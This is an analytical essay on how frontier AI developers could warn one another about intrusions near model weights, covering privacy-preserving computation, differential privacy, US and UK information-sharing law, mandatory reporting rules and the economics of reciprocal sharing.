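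A dishonest participant can submit guesses. Suppose A suspects that a particular hacking group has broken into B. A can fill its list with addresses the group is known to use and see whether any match. Here B would see the match too, but would wrongly conclude that A was another victim. Limiting the length of lists would stop A from guessing all 4.3 billion addresses, but not from trying a few hundred well-chosen ones.

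### Looking for a common attacker among six

When developers compare lists in pairs, B learns which developer shares its attacker. Comparing lists as a group can hide this. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a protocol that reveals an address only to members that hold it, and only if at least t members do.

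When t is two, each address can be pictured as a line through zero on a graph, set by a secret key that the members share. For every address in its logs, a member sends one point on that address's line to a central computer, the aggregator. Two points for the same address lie on a line through zero, while points for different addresses almost never do. The aggregator can therefore spot a match, but without the key it can't tell which address matched. It then tells the members concerned which of their entries matched.

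B would learn that at least one of the other five had seen the address, but not which one. But the aggregator learns that B and D have a match, so whoever runs it knows which two companies to ask about. If a member gives it the secret key, it can also find the addresses by hashing every possible address. Another version by Arpaci and colleagues divides the key among several holders. It protects the addresses as long as at least one holder doesn't collude with the aggregator, but it needs more communication.

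Speed should not be an obstacle for six developers. In a test on real network logs, the protocol compared lists from 33 institutions, each with up to 144,045 addresses, in 170 seconds. The previous best method would have taken several days. The work grows with the number of possible combinations of t members, and when t is 2, six developers form only 15 combinations.

The logs came from CANARIE, which provides network services to Canadian universities and research institutions. The 106 institutions in its intrusion detection programme look for outside addresses that have contacted several of them within a set time. According to Arpaci and colleagues, this simple test catches 95% of attacks that target more than one institution. The experiment shows that the protocol can handle real data, but it doesn't show that anyone relies on the protocol, because the institutions still send CANARIE their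 logs in readable form.

*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) describes the adoption of such joint computations in general as "limited and isolated" and attributes this to their slow performance. It lists Google's Private Join and Compute and Meta's Private Lift as early uses. Google and Meta, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, therefore have relevant experience. The Forum has not published its procedures, so its members could already be comparing indicators this way.

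### Adding up losses in secret

Private set intersection is a special case of secure multi-party computation, which lets a group run an agreed calculation on private inputs and reveal only the result. Suppose the six developers want to know what intrusions cost them in total last year. Each developer splits its cost into six random pieces, some of them negative, that add up to the true figure. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Each developer then adds up the six pieces it holds and announces the subtotal. The six subtotals add up to the group's total, but no single piece reveals anything about a company's cost.

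*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a platform of the same name, which researchers at MIT built to do this kind of calculation with encrypted data. Companies encrypt their answers, a central computer adds them up without decrypting them, and the companies jointly decrypt only the totals. The researchers asked large companies which of 171 security measures they had adopted, which failures had led to incidents, and what those incidents had cost.

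Accounts differ on the number of companies. Security Magazine's *MIT launches SCRAM, a tool to help enterprise security prioritize investments* (2020) gives seven, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in revenue. Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* gives six. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) mentions that one company had formatted its data wrongly, which might explain the difference.

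The companies reported about 49 incidents. According to Dark Reading, failures in managing security logs were the most expensive, at almost $6 million. *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* (Conner-Simons, 2020) adds that the three costliest kinds of failure each caused losses of more than $1 million. These figures could help a company decide where to spend its security budget, but they could not help it find an intruder.

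*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a later run that collected data from 25 large members of an unnamed American sharing organisation. The run covered 22 security measures and incidents that had cost more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. Only three companies had any such incidents, and their four incidents cost $580,000 in total. The participants had expected much larger losses, and several suggested that companies willing to take part were better protected than most.

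With so few incidents, the totals reveal a lot about individual companies. SCRAM releases losses in broad bands, so the researchers could see that two companies had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and the other between $5,000 and $50,000. To estimate the largest loss for their risk model, they subtracted $50,000 from the total for the company in the lower band and another $50,000 for the smaller loss in the upper band. That left $480,000, and they estimated the loss at $450,000.

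One of the three companies could infer more by also subtracting its own loss. If it was in the upper band and had lost $100,000, it could work out that the other company in its band had lost between $430,000 and $475,000. The breakdown by security measure gives more clues. SCRAM divides the cost of an incident equally among the measures that failed, and two measures for protecting backups each account for exactly $75,000, so a reader might guess that both failed in the same incident.

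The encryption worked as intended in this case, because it is designed only to hide the inputs. People can still infer information from the output. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, SCRAM's creators acknowledged that individual incidents could leak when the sample was small.

The six developers could use SCRAM to count how many of them had found an intruder near their model weights. A count of four would indicate a serious campaign without identifying any of the victims. If the count were one, B would know that it was the only victim, and each of the others would know only that the victim was one of five developers, as with an unnamed report. A count of six would reveal that every developer had found an intruder.

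### Adding noise to the answers

Statisticians often protect small groups by making the results less exact. In randomised response, each person answers a sensitive question truthfully only some of the time. For example, each developer could secretly toss two coins before saying whether it has had an intruder near its weights. If both come up heads, it lies, and otherwise it tells the truth. It therefore tells the truth with probability 3/4, and any developer that answers "yes" can claim that it tossed two heads.

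If k of the six are victims, the expected number of "yes" answers is

6 × 1/4 + k × (3/4 − 1/4) = 1.5 + 0.5k

Each answer has a variance of 3/4 × 1/4, so the standard deviation of the count is √(6 × 3/16), or about 1.06. One more victim raises the expected count by only 0.5, less than half the standard deviation.

| "Yes" answers | Probability with no victim | Probability with one victim |
|---|---|---|
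| 0 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 13% | 22% |
| 4 or more | 4% | 8% |

A reader who thought no victim and one victim were equally likely before seeing the count would guess right about 60% of the time after seeing it, compared with 50% by chance.

The method works well for large groups. Among 6,000 respondents, 1,000 victims raise the expected count from 1,500 to 2,000, while the standard deviation is only about 34. The developers could repeat their survey every week to average out the noise, but if they tossed the coins again each time, anyone who could link a developer's answers from week to week would eventually learn its true answer.

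Differential privacy gives a general measure of this protection, called ε. Changing one participant's data can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. In the coin survey, a victim is three times as likely as a non-victim to answer "yes", so ε is the natural logarithm of three, or about 1.1.

A trusted party can achieve similar protection with less noise by collecting true answers and altering only the final result. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, give the example of 100 companies that each report the share of their computers with the latest security update. No company can change the average by more than one percentage point. With ε set to one, the published average is within three points of the true one 95% of the time. If only six companies took part,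 each could change the average by almost 17 points. The margin would grow to 50 points in either direction, so a published average of 50% would give readers almost no information.

Even an accurate result can harm everyone in the group. If none of the 100 companies has updated any computers, readers will probably see a figure near zero and think badly of all of them. Clark and colleagues call this the binomial pathology and point out that differential privacy isn't designed to prevent it. Differential privacy only limits how much one company's data add to what readers learn. A customer who heard that nearly every frontier developer had been broken into could worry about B without knowing B's answer.

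SCRAM's researchers had the same problem, because the platform had few contributors and its users could accept little noise. *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022) presents an alternative for SCRAM's counts called deniable privacy.

### What the methods can't pass on

None of these methods would convey the most useful part of B's warning, which is how the intruder used a stolen key and moved towards the weights. Private set intersection also doesn't help a developer the intruder hasn't reached yet. A might need to replace its cloud keys today, but the address won't appear in its logs until the attack begins. In the design by Arpaci and colleagues, institutions that find a match then share the address through an ordinary threat-sharing platform, so B would have to decide again whether to identify itself.

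The methods also can't verify what participants submit. A developer that wants to look secure can report no incidents, and one that hasn't searched its logs properly may report none in good faith. Reynolds and colleagues could check files before upload, but they couldn't clean the data afterwards because they never saw individual entries. By contrast, an analyst at an intermediary could have asked B for its logs.

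Matching also fails against a careful intruder that changes its addresses and files for each target. The developers could compare standard codes for attack methods instead, since stealing a cloud key would have the same code at every company. But so many criminals steal cloud keys that a match would not show that B and D had the same intruder.

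## Do government hubs and legal protections make reporting safer?

By matching encrypted lists, B can learn that another developer has seen the same address, but not who is behind it. A government may already know, so B could report what it has seen to a government hub, a public body or programme that collects threat reports from companies and redistributes them. But the same government can also investigate B, regulate it and buy from its competitors.

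### What a hub can add

Suppose B reports the intruder's address to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Officials find that the same address contacted a telephone company last month, and an intelligence agency links it to a foreign spy service. The officials warn all six developers that this service is using stolen cloud keys to look for model weights. B could not have learned about the telephone company or the spy service from the other five developers.

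Supporters of hubs emphasise this ability to compare victims. Tatyana Bolton, who heads a coalition of industrial security companies, says in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that company reports let the government spot large campaigns across sectors and warn other potential victims. Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the group in the United States, and information went to 80 other countries whose networks the group had also targeted. Brown says the sharing law strengthened the response, though nobody knows how much companies would have told the FBI without it.

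A hub can also hide B in a way that a private intermediary can't, because a government warning need not have started with a developer at all. It could come from an intercepted message, an ally or a victim in another industry. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that no developer reported anything, and divides the other 50% equally among its five competitors. B's share is then 10%, compared with 20% for an unnamed report inside the group. If identification by its rivals would cost B $5 million, as in the earlier example, its expected loss from them falls from $1 million to $500,000. (The effective anonymity set is only about 4.5, because A leans towards one answer, but that answer does B no harm.)

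This works only if officials sometimes warn developers based on intelligence alone. If every warning follows a developer's report, readers will soon notice. Like any other intermediary, officials also have to recognise that a rented cloud account points to A or B.

Government agencies may also fail to pass the warning on. An inspectors general report, as summarised by Mondaq, found that federal bodies were reluctant to share indicators widely. Some preferred to share only within the government or with the sector they oversee, while others feared disrupting ongoing operations. Many had no way to turn classified information into a form companies could receive. B might therefore hand over its evidence and help an investigation without the other five developers hearing anything.

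### The same government in other roles

The official who takes B's call may be discreet, but others in government have different responsibilities. A regulator may want to know why B's defences failed, and the Defense Department may be choosing between B's model and A's. Members of Congress can demand documents, as they did from OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. B can't easily distinguish an agency that wants to help it from an administration with many other interests.

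A hub can also lose what it collects. In November 2026 intruders got into some systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' confidential reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN said they had reached "a limited subset of its systems" (Parker 2026, *As The U.S. Treasury Is Targeted By A Cybersecurity Attack*). The system for filing reports in batches was down for more than 24 hours, so banks had to file them one at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Treasury information chief spent three days vibecoding Civilization game clone*. Neither account shows that the intruders took any bank's reports. Parker also cites a New York Times report that an AI hacking tool called Artex had targeted the CIA and two other intelligence bodies, the sort of agencies that would compare B's evidence with their own.

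### CISA 2015, provision by provision

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with the agency) removes some of these risks for companies that share two kinds of information. One is a defensive measure, such as a rule that blocks the intruder's address. The other is a cyber threat indicator, which the Act defines more broadly than engineers define an indicator of compromise. It is information necessary to describe or identify, among other things:

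- an attacker's scouting of a network;
- a security flaw, or a way of exploiting it;
- a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an attacker in;
- the channel through which an attacker controls malicious software;
- the harm an incident caused, including a description of what the attacker took.

So the Act can cover how B's intruder got in as well as the address it used.

The Act lets a company share indicators with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the codified text on GovInfo. The company must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Companies that receive an indicator must respect any lawful restrictions the sender puts on it. The Act may therefore give a TLP label more legal weight in the United States than the label has on its own, although the Act sets no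 specific penalty for ignoring one.

**Liability.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing or receiving an indicator if the company followed the Act. This protects B from a lawsuit over the warning, but not from a customer who sues because B let the intruder in. When a company sends an indicator to the federal government electronically, it generally gets this protection only if it uses the system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If B emails an official at another department instead, it keeps most of the Act's other protections but may lose this one.

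Companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or defensive measures, or by helping one another with a threat, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. They still may not exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The public can't use federal or state freedom-of-information laws to obtain what a company shared under the Act, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains. The company also keeps trade secret protection and legal privilege for material it gives the federal government. The Act doesn't guarantee this for material that B's lawyers send to five competitors.

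**Regulatory use.** Federal agencies may use shared indicators for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting espionage. They may not use the indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activity, and the text on GovInfo puts a similar limit on state and local governments. Federal, state and local governments can all draw on indicators when they write general cybersecurity rules. A regulator that learns of B's intrusion from a newspaper can still investigate it.

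These provisions all protect B from governments and courts, but none of them stops A from working out from the warning that B was the victim.

### Which facts fall outside the Act?

The definition covers only "necessary" information, which excludes much of what would embarrass a developer. The table shows how the definition would likely apply to B's full account and to two other reports a developer might want to make.

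| Fact | Is it a cyber threat indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder's address, file fingerprint and domain name | Yes | They identify the attack |
| The stolen key and the route towards the weights | Yes, for the most part | They describe how the intruder beat B's defences |
| The fact that the intruder copied weights | Yes | The definition includes what an attacker took |
| B's name | Usually not | Others can recognise the attack without it |
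| The name of the engineer who ignored an alarm | No | B must remove personal details unrelated to the threat |
| B's lost sales and nervous customers | Doubtful | They are harm of a kind, but nobody needs them to spot the intruder |
| What B's unreleased model can do | No | It describes a product |
| A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen | Disputable | It beats a safeguard, but not one that protects a computer system |
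| A rival copying a model by asking it millions of questions | Disputable | The Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service |

The last case is distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's answers. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, warned Congress about industrial-scale distillation by foreign rivals that ignore a developer's terms. If they also use stolen accounts or get past technical barriers, a lawyer could argue that the Act applies. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover a lot of what AI requires. He would still "absolutely" like Congress to add distillation.

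Two of the Forum's three categories, vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern, therefore include information that the Act may not protect. This helps explain why Meserole asked in June 2026 for clearer guidance on antitrust, export controls and public disclosure even though the Act was in force. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

The Act is already fairly clear about how antitrust law applies to sharing information about B's intrusion. It doesn't settle how the law applies to a warning that B's next model can help design a weapon, which also tells competitors about B's plans. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they were referring to technical data about attacks.

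Export control is a problem even when everyone works in California, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. The rules make exceptions for some disclosures of software flaws and for incident response. A detailed account of how B stores and runs its newest model might not be covered by those exceptions, so B's lawyers would want to know the nationality of everyone who will read it, and checking that alone could take days.

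A company that volunteers information other than an indicator has to rely on the ordinary exemption for confidential business information to prevent public disclosure. An agency or a judge might later decide that the exemption doesn't apply.

### Lapses and the December deadline

CISA 2015 originally had a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it in short instalments:

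| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary funding law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to the original expiry |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another temporary funding law |

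The February renewal changed only the expiry date, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes. Backdating the renewal helped companies that had kept sharing in October 2025, but they could not have counted on that at the time.

Most of Congress appears to favour a longer renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a provision that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House passed a defence bill with a section that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk (2026), 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that section in the final bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, since a vote to start had failed by 50 to 46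 in July. (The motion had a majority but needed 60 votes.)

On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a combined package. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reports that the package would fund the government beyond 11 December and might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not released the text, and the article does not mention CISA 2015. The package could renew the Act for nine years if it keeps the House's section, or for a few weeks or months if it only extends the government's funding. If Congress does neither, the Act will lapse for a third time.

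The date of B's warning could matter a great deal, because information shared while the Act is in force stays protected after the Act expires. If B sends its warning on 10 December, it keeps the protections permanently, but if it waits until the 14th to finish its investigation, they may depend on Congress backdating the next renewal too.

The lapses also indicate that companies seem to depend on the Act less than the business associations suggest. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) concludes that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on sharing. Daniel also hasn't seen "too much change", although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His members already had contracts, habits and lawyers who knew the subject. A developer that has never told its competitors about an intrusion is closer to those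 new organisations.

### The automated feed

CISA 2015 required DHS to build a system for receiving indicators, and the agency CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. Companies and public bodies send indicators in a machine-readable format, and AIS distributes them to other participants for free.

CISA knows who submitted each indicator, but the submitter can choose whether CISA may reveal its identity to everyone, only to federal bodies, or to nobody. DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) confirms that a company must consent before CISA gives its identity to other federal bodies. The standard format also leaves less room for wording that could identify the submitter. An address from B would appear among indicators from banks, hospitals and software firms, so A would have no particular reason to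 suspect that it came from a developer.

The programme has shrunk, however, and its volume depends on very few contributors:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2024, 18 of the 105 participants were federal bodies. Volume fell after 2020 largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record. Most of the recovery in 2024 also came from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators open to all participants and 83% of those for federal bodies.

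The platform sends AIS the indicators that its customers contribute. This could hide a victim well, since even CISA might see only the platform's name. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of the anonymity set, which may be much larger than 87 for an indicator sent through the platform and much smaller for an unusual one.

The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit participants, which suggests that fear of exposure was not the main reason for the decline. But the evidence from participants is weak, because only 10 of the 135 that the inspector general approached gave feedback. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but companies that had left in disappointment would have had little reason to reply.

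AIS would be a safe place to share B's address but a poor way to warn five developers about it. AIS averaged about 28,000 items a day in 2024, so A's software might block the address without anyone at A learning that it mattered. AIS is also not suited to explaining how the intruder moved from a rented account towards the weights.

### Where could a developer report today?

The Commerce Department's AI standards centre knows frontier models better than any other government body. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Many developers already have voluntary channels with it, mainly so it can test their models. Its staff would understand why an intruder near the weights is serious, and B may already know them.

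Government hubs may be unable to promise B much. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the news agency that someone had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. B would want to know who reads a report after it reaches the centre, and that may have changed since B signed its agreement. The centre is also outside DHS, so an emailed report might not get CISA 2015's liability protection.

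The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by DHS, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether DHS has set it up. Even with hundreds of members, an AI-ISAC would do little to hide the identity of a developer whose weights someone tried to steal. In June 2026 Meserole urged policymakers to build on existing channels rather than create new institutions, arguing that this would be faster and more effective.

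The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it collects findings about software flaws from the government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but can't order a company to fix anything. Federal News Network calls it a Treasury programme, though at the launch the administration had not said which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. Industry groups wrote in July that Gold Eagle depends on CISA 2015's protections. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

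A developer reporting a software flaw usually has no victim to protect. If B's model finds a hole in a common web server, B can report it under its own name and get credit for the discovery. Gold Eagle could also accept one part of B's warning, the flaw that let the intruder in, since it is in a tool that the other developers probably use. B could report that flaw without mentioning the intrusion, and the tool's maker could fix it for everybody. The other developers would then close the hole without knowing that they should also search their logs for an intruder who had already used it.

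The White House also has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, but it announced no procedure for companies to report an attack. B would probably call the FBI or CISA, as a bank or a power company would, and perhaps someone it knows at the AI centre.

### The British arrangement

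Britain separates the body that helps victims from the body that punishes them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, combines company reports with secret intelligence but doesn't regulate anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies that fail to protect personal data. In a 2023 memorandum, the two agreed that the NCSC would not pass on what a victim told it without the victim's consent. The commissioner also promised to look at how cooperation with the NCSC could reduce a company's penalty.

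For a company in B's position, that promise addresses the fear of a regulator more directly than CISA 2015 does. It covers the whole conversation about an incident, including the embarrassing parts. British freedom-of-information law also exempts GCHQ's material, with no expiry date. But the memorandum is not a statute, and the two bodies could change it. Britain also has no direct equivalent of CISA 2015's antitrust exemption or its protection from lawsuits.

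Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of its counterpart, the American AI centre. The institute mainly tests models and researches their risks, so a developer with an intruder in its systems would still need the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). All six Forum members are American companies, and speaking to British officials in confidence would not protect them from American regulators.

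### When the law requires a report

B may be required to tell a government. Five sets of rules could apply, although two had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does theft of weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 5 days after the developer learns of a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office, in confidence | Yes |
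| California's frontier AI law | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, exempt from public-records requests | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state office | Depends on the amended definition |
| US critical-infrastructure rule, pending | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred | CISA, exempt from public-records requests | Probably |
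| US securities law | 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material | The public | Only if it would matter to investors |

The EU has the clearest reporting rule. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, even if they decline to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025. The code lists the theft of model weights as an example of a serious breach.

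California's law, by contrast, would require B to report a theft of weights only if somebody was hurt. The state may not learn that a foreign government has a copy of a frontier model until someone uses it to cause harm or the press reports the theft. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports it receives each year. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office will face the same problem that SCRAM's researchers had with their four incidents.

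New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that counted the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. If the final definition matches California's, developers will have to report incidents sooner in New York than in California, but they won't have to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

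National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the critical-infrastructure rule would cover companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, unless they count as small businesses. Companies would have to report substantial incidents, such as a serious loss of confidentiality, and the theft of a model's weights would surely qualify. They would also have to report ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule was in its final review on 1 October and is likely to take effect in early 2027. The law behind it bars agencies, with some exceptions, from punishing a company solely on the basis of these reports. It gives voluntary reports the same protection, so it could cover some of what CISA 2015 leaves out.

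Securities law gives no anonymity, because the company has to announce the incident under its own name. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety. The duty affects the four Forum members with publicly traded shares. The theft of a company's best model could matter to its investors even if nobody can put a price on it.

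In B's actual case, an intruder got close to the weights, and B doesn't know whether the intruder copied anything. California would not require a report, and New York probably would not. Securities law would rarely apply. The critical-infrastructure rule might require a report, depending on what else the intruder reached, and EU law might, depending on whether the breach was serious. B could plausibly conclude that it doesn't have to report to anyone, which makes its warning to the other five developers more valuable.

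### Does sharing trigger a reporting duty?

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The five sets of rules in the table, read literally, create little danger of this. In each, the duty depends on what happened, what the company knows or how it judges the consequences, so sending a warning to A doesn't make a minor incident reportable.

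But the warning is evidence of what B knew and when. Suppose B tells the others on Tuesday that an intruder "probably copied part of the weights", and reports to the EU nine days later, after its investigators have confirmed it. The AI Office could use the warning to argue that the five-day reporting period began on Tuesday. B's lawyers will anticipate this and either change the sentence to "unusual activity near a storage system" or hold the warning until the formal report is ready. The Forum's prediction is therefore plausible for the wording and timing of warnings, where candour is most valuable.

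Recipients have a similar problem. If A searches its logs for B's address and finds it, A may have an incident of its own to report. A company that fears reporting has a reason not to search thoroughly.

Even a small increase in the chance of having to file a formal report might keep B from sending its warning. In the earlier example with a perfect intermediary, B gained only $550,000 overall by sending it. Suppose a formal report would cost B $5 million in lawyers, staff time and follow-up questions. If sending the warning raised the chance of having to file one by just over 11 percentage points, B would do better to stay silent.

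A duty to report publicly can also encourage sharing. If B has to announce its intrusion within days, it has little left to hide from its competitors. In the example with five candidates and a possible loss of $50 million, an unnamed warning had an expected cost of $10 million. If there is a more than 80% chance that the intrusion will be publicly disclosed anyway, the warning adds less than $2 million in expected cost, and B sends it. Confidential reports to a regulator don't have this effect, because B still has a secret to keep from its rivals.

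There is little evidence from practice. California's law has applied since January 2026, but the Forum's accounts of its sharing give no figures from before or after that date. American banks provide better evidence, because they have had to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of a serious incident since 2022, and thousands of financial firms still belong to FS-ISAC. Mandatory reporting evidently doesn't end voluntary sharing, although membership figures can't show what banks now leave out of their warnings.

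Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by barring regulators from using a warning to other companies as proof of when a deadline began. B could then write "probably" in its Tuesday warning without its lawyers deleting it. Regulators would lose that evidence, but without the rule B's lawyers would probably have kept the sentence out of the warning anyway.

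## Can a small group share candidly when everyone knows who was attacked?

B could also sign its warning. Leaving its name off protects B only a little in a group of six, and it deprives the other developers of details they need. The members could instead accept that everyone will know who was attacked. Each would then warn the others because it expects warnings in return, and the group would expel any member that misused what it learned.

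A signed warning is easier to act on because A's engineers can phone B directly instead of sending questions through an intermediary. Members can also see who contributes, so if C has sent nothing for two years, the others can ask why.

### Why B might pay to warn its rivals

The earlier examples treated B's warning as a single decision. Developers in the same group face that decision again and again, which economists call a repeated game. Suppose, with new invented figures, that each of the six developers has one serious intrusion a year. Sending a signed warning costs the victim $3 million, net of any help it gets with that intrusion, and the warning is worth $1 million to each of the five recipients. If everyone shares, each developer loses $3 million a year from its own warning and gains $5 million from the others' warnings, for a net gain of $2 million.

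If B stays silent this year, it saves $3 million. But if the others find out and cut it off for good, it loses $2 million a year from next year on. How much that matters depends on how long B expects the exchange to last. Let δ be the chance, in any year, that the exchange is still running a year later with B in it. Ignoring interest, B's future gains in millions of dollars are

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ)

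If δ is 0.9, B's future gains from sharing are worth $18 million, so B pays the $3 million to send a warning and protect them. If δ is 0.5, they are worth only $2 million, so B keeps quiet. B breaks even when δ is 0.6, the cost of sending one warning divided by the value of the five it receives.

The same calculation shows a limit to reciprocity. With δ at 0.9, B will bear a cost of up to $18 million to stay in the group. If B is about to raise money and expects a warning to cost it $30 million, it will not send the warning, however often it has shared before. Reciprocity therefore works better for routine reports than for reports of an intruder near the model weights.

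A member that expects to leave has little future benefit to lose by withholding warnings. A known end date for the whole exchange is worse. If the exchange were certain to close in December, no member would have a reason to sacrifice anything to warn the others in its final year. Everyone would foresee this, so no one would do so the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The Forum's three-year funding commitment sets a minimum, not an end date, so sharing need not break down this way.

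Reciprocity also fails with a member that doesn't need the others. Suppose A expects to win the market and thinks its systems will soon look nothing like its competitors'. If each warning is worth only $500,000 to A, it receives $2.5 million a year in warnings while sharing its own costs it $3 million. It would do better to stop sharing, even if the exchange were certain to last for ever. A developer that believes nobody can break into its network gets nothing from the warnings. Expulsion wouldn't hurt it, so it could freely use a rival's intrusion to win a customer.

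The others also have to notice when a member stays silent, but a hidden intrusion looks the same to them as no intrusion. Hiding an intrusion saves B $3 million and puts $18 million of future gains at risk, so B does better to hide it if the chance of being caught is below one in six. The group could require a minimum number of warnings from each member, but this would punish companies with good defences and encourage the rest to send trivial reports. Meserole told Congress that channels for frontier AI risks should put meaningful information ahead of volume, and a quota would do the opposite.

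A small group is also fragile, because each member that stops sharing reduces what the rest receive:

| Members still sharing | Value of the warnings each receives in a year | Lowest δ at which sharing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9 million | 0.33 |
| 6 | $5 million | 0.60 |
| 5 | $4 million | 0.75 |
| 4 | $3 million | 1.00 |
| 3 | $2 million | Sharing never pays |

On these figures, an exchange among six developers would in practice end if two of them left. A group of ten would withstand departures better, but each victim would then reveal its intrusion to nine rivals, which would probably raise the $3 million cost.

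The Frontier Model Forum mentions neither a duty to contribute nor a penalty for misuse in its February 2026 progress update. Its unpublished agreement may contain both.

### What the reactor operators tell one another

American utilities have relied on peer pressure of this kind since 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO works alongside the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the utilities pay for it and their chief executives dominate its board.

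The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent INPO inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, so engineers from one utility saw another's problems firsthand.

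INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the site had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for the conference guests, INPO announced only the sites with a 1. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory, according to Claims Journal (2010), and an executive at one member company said the other chief executives challenged those with poor results.

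When an inspection produces a lesson that other plants could use, INPO shares it with engineers on a private website without naming the plant. The lesson goes to everyone who runs a reactor, but even in this industry only a few dozen people at the top learn the names. B could do something similar by giving its name to the other five heads of security and asking them to leave it out when they brief their staff.

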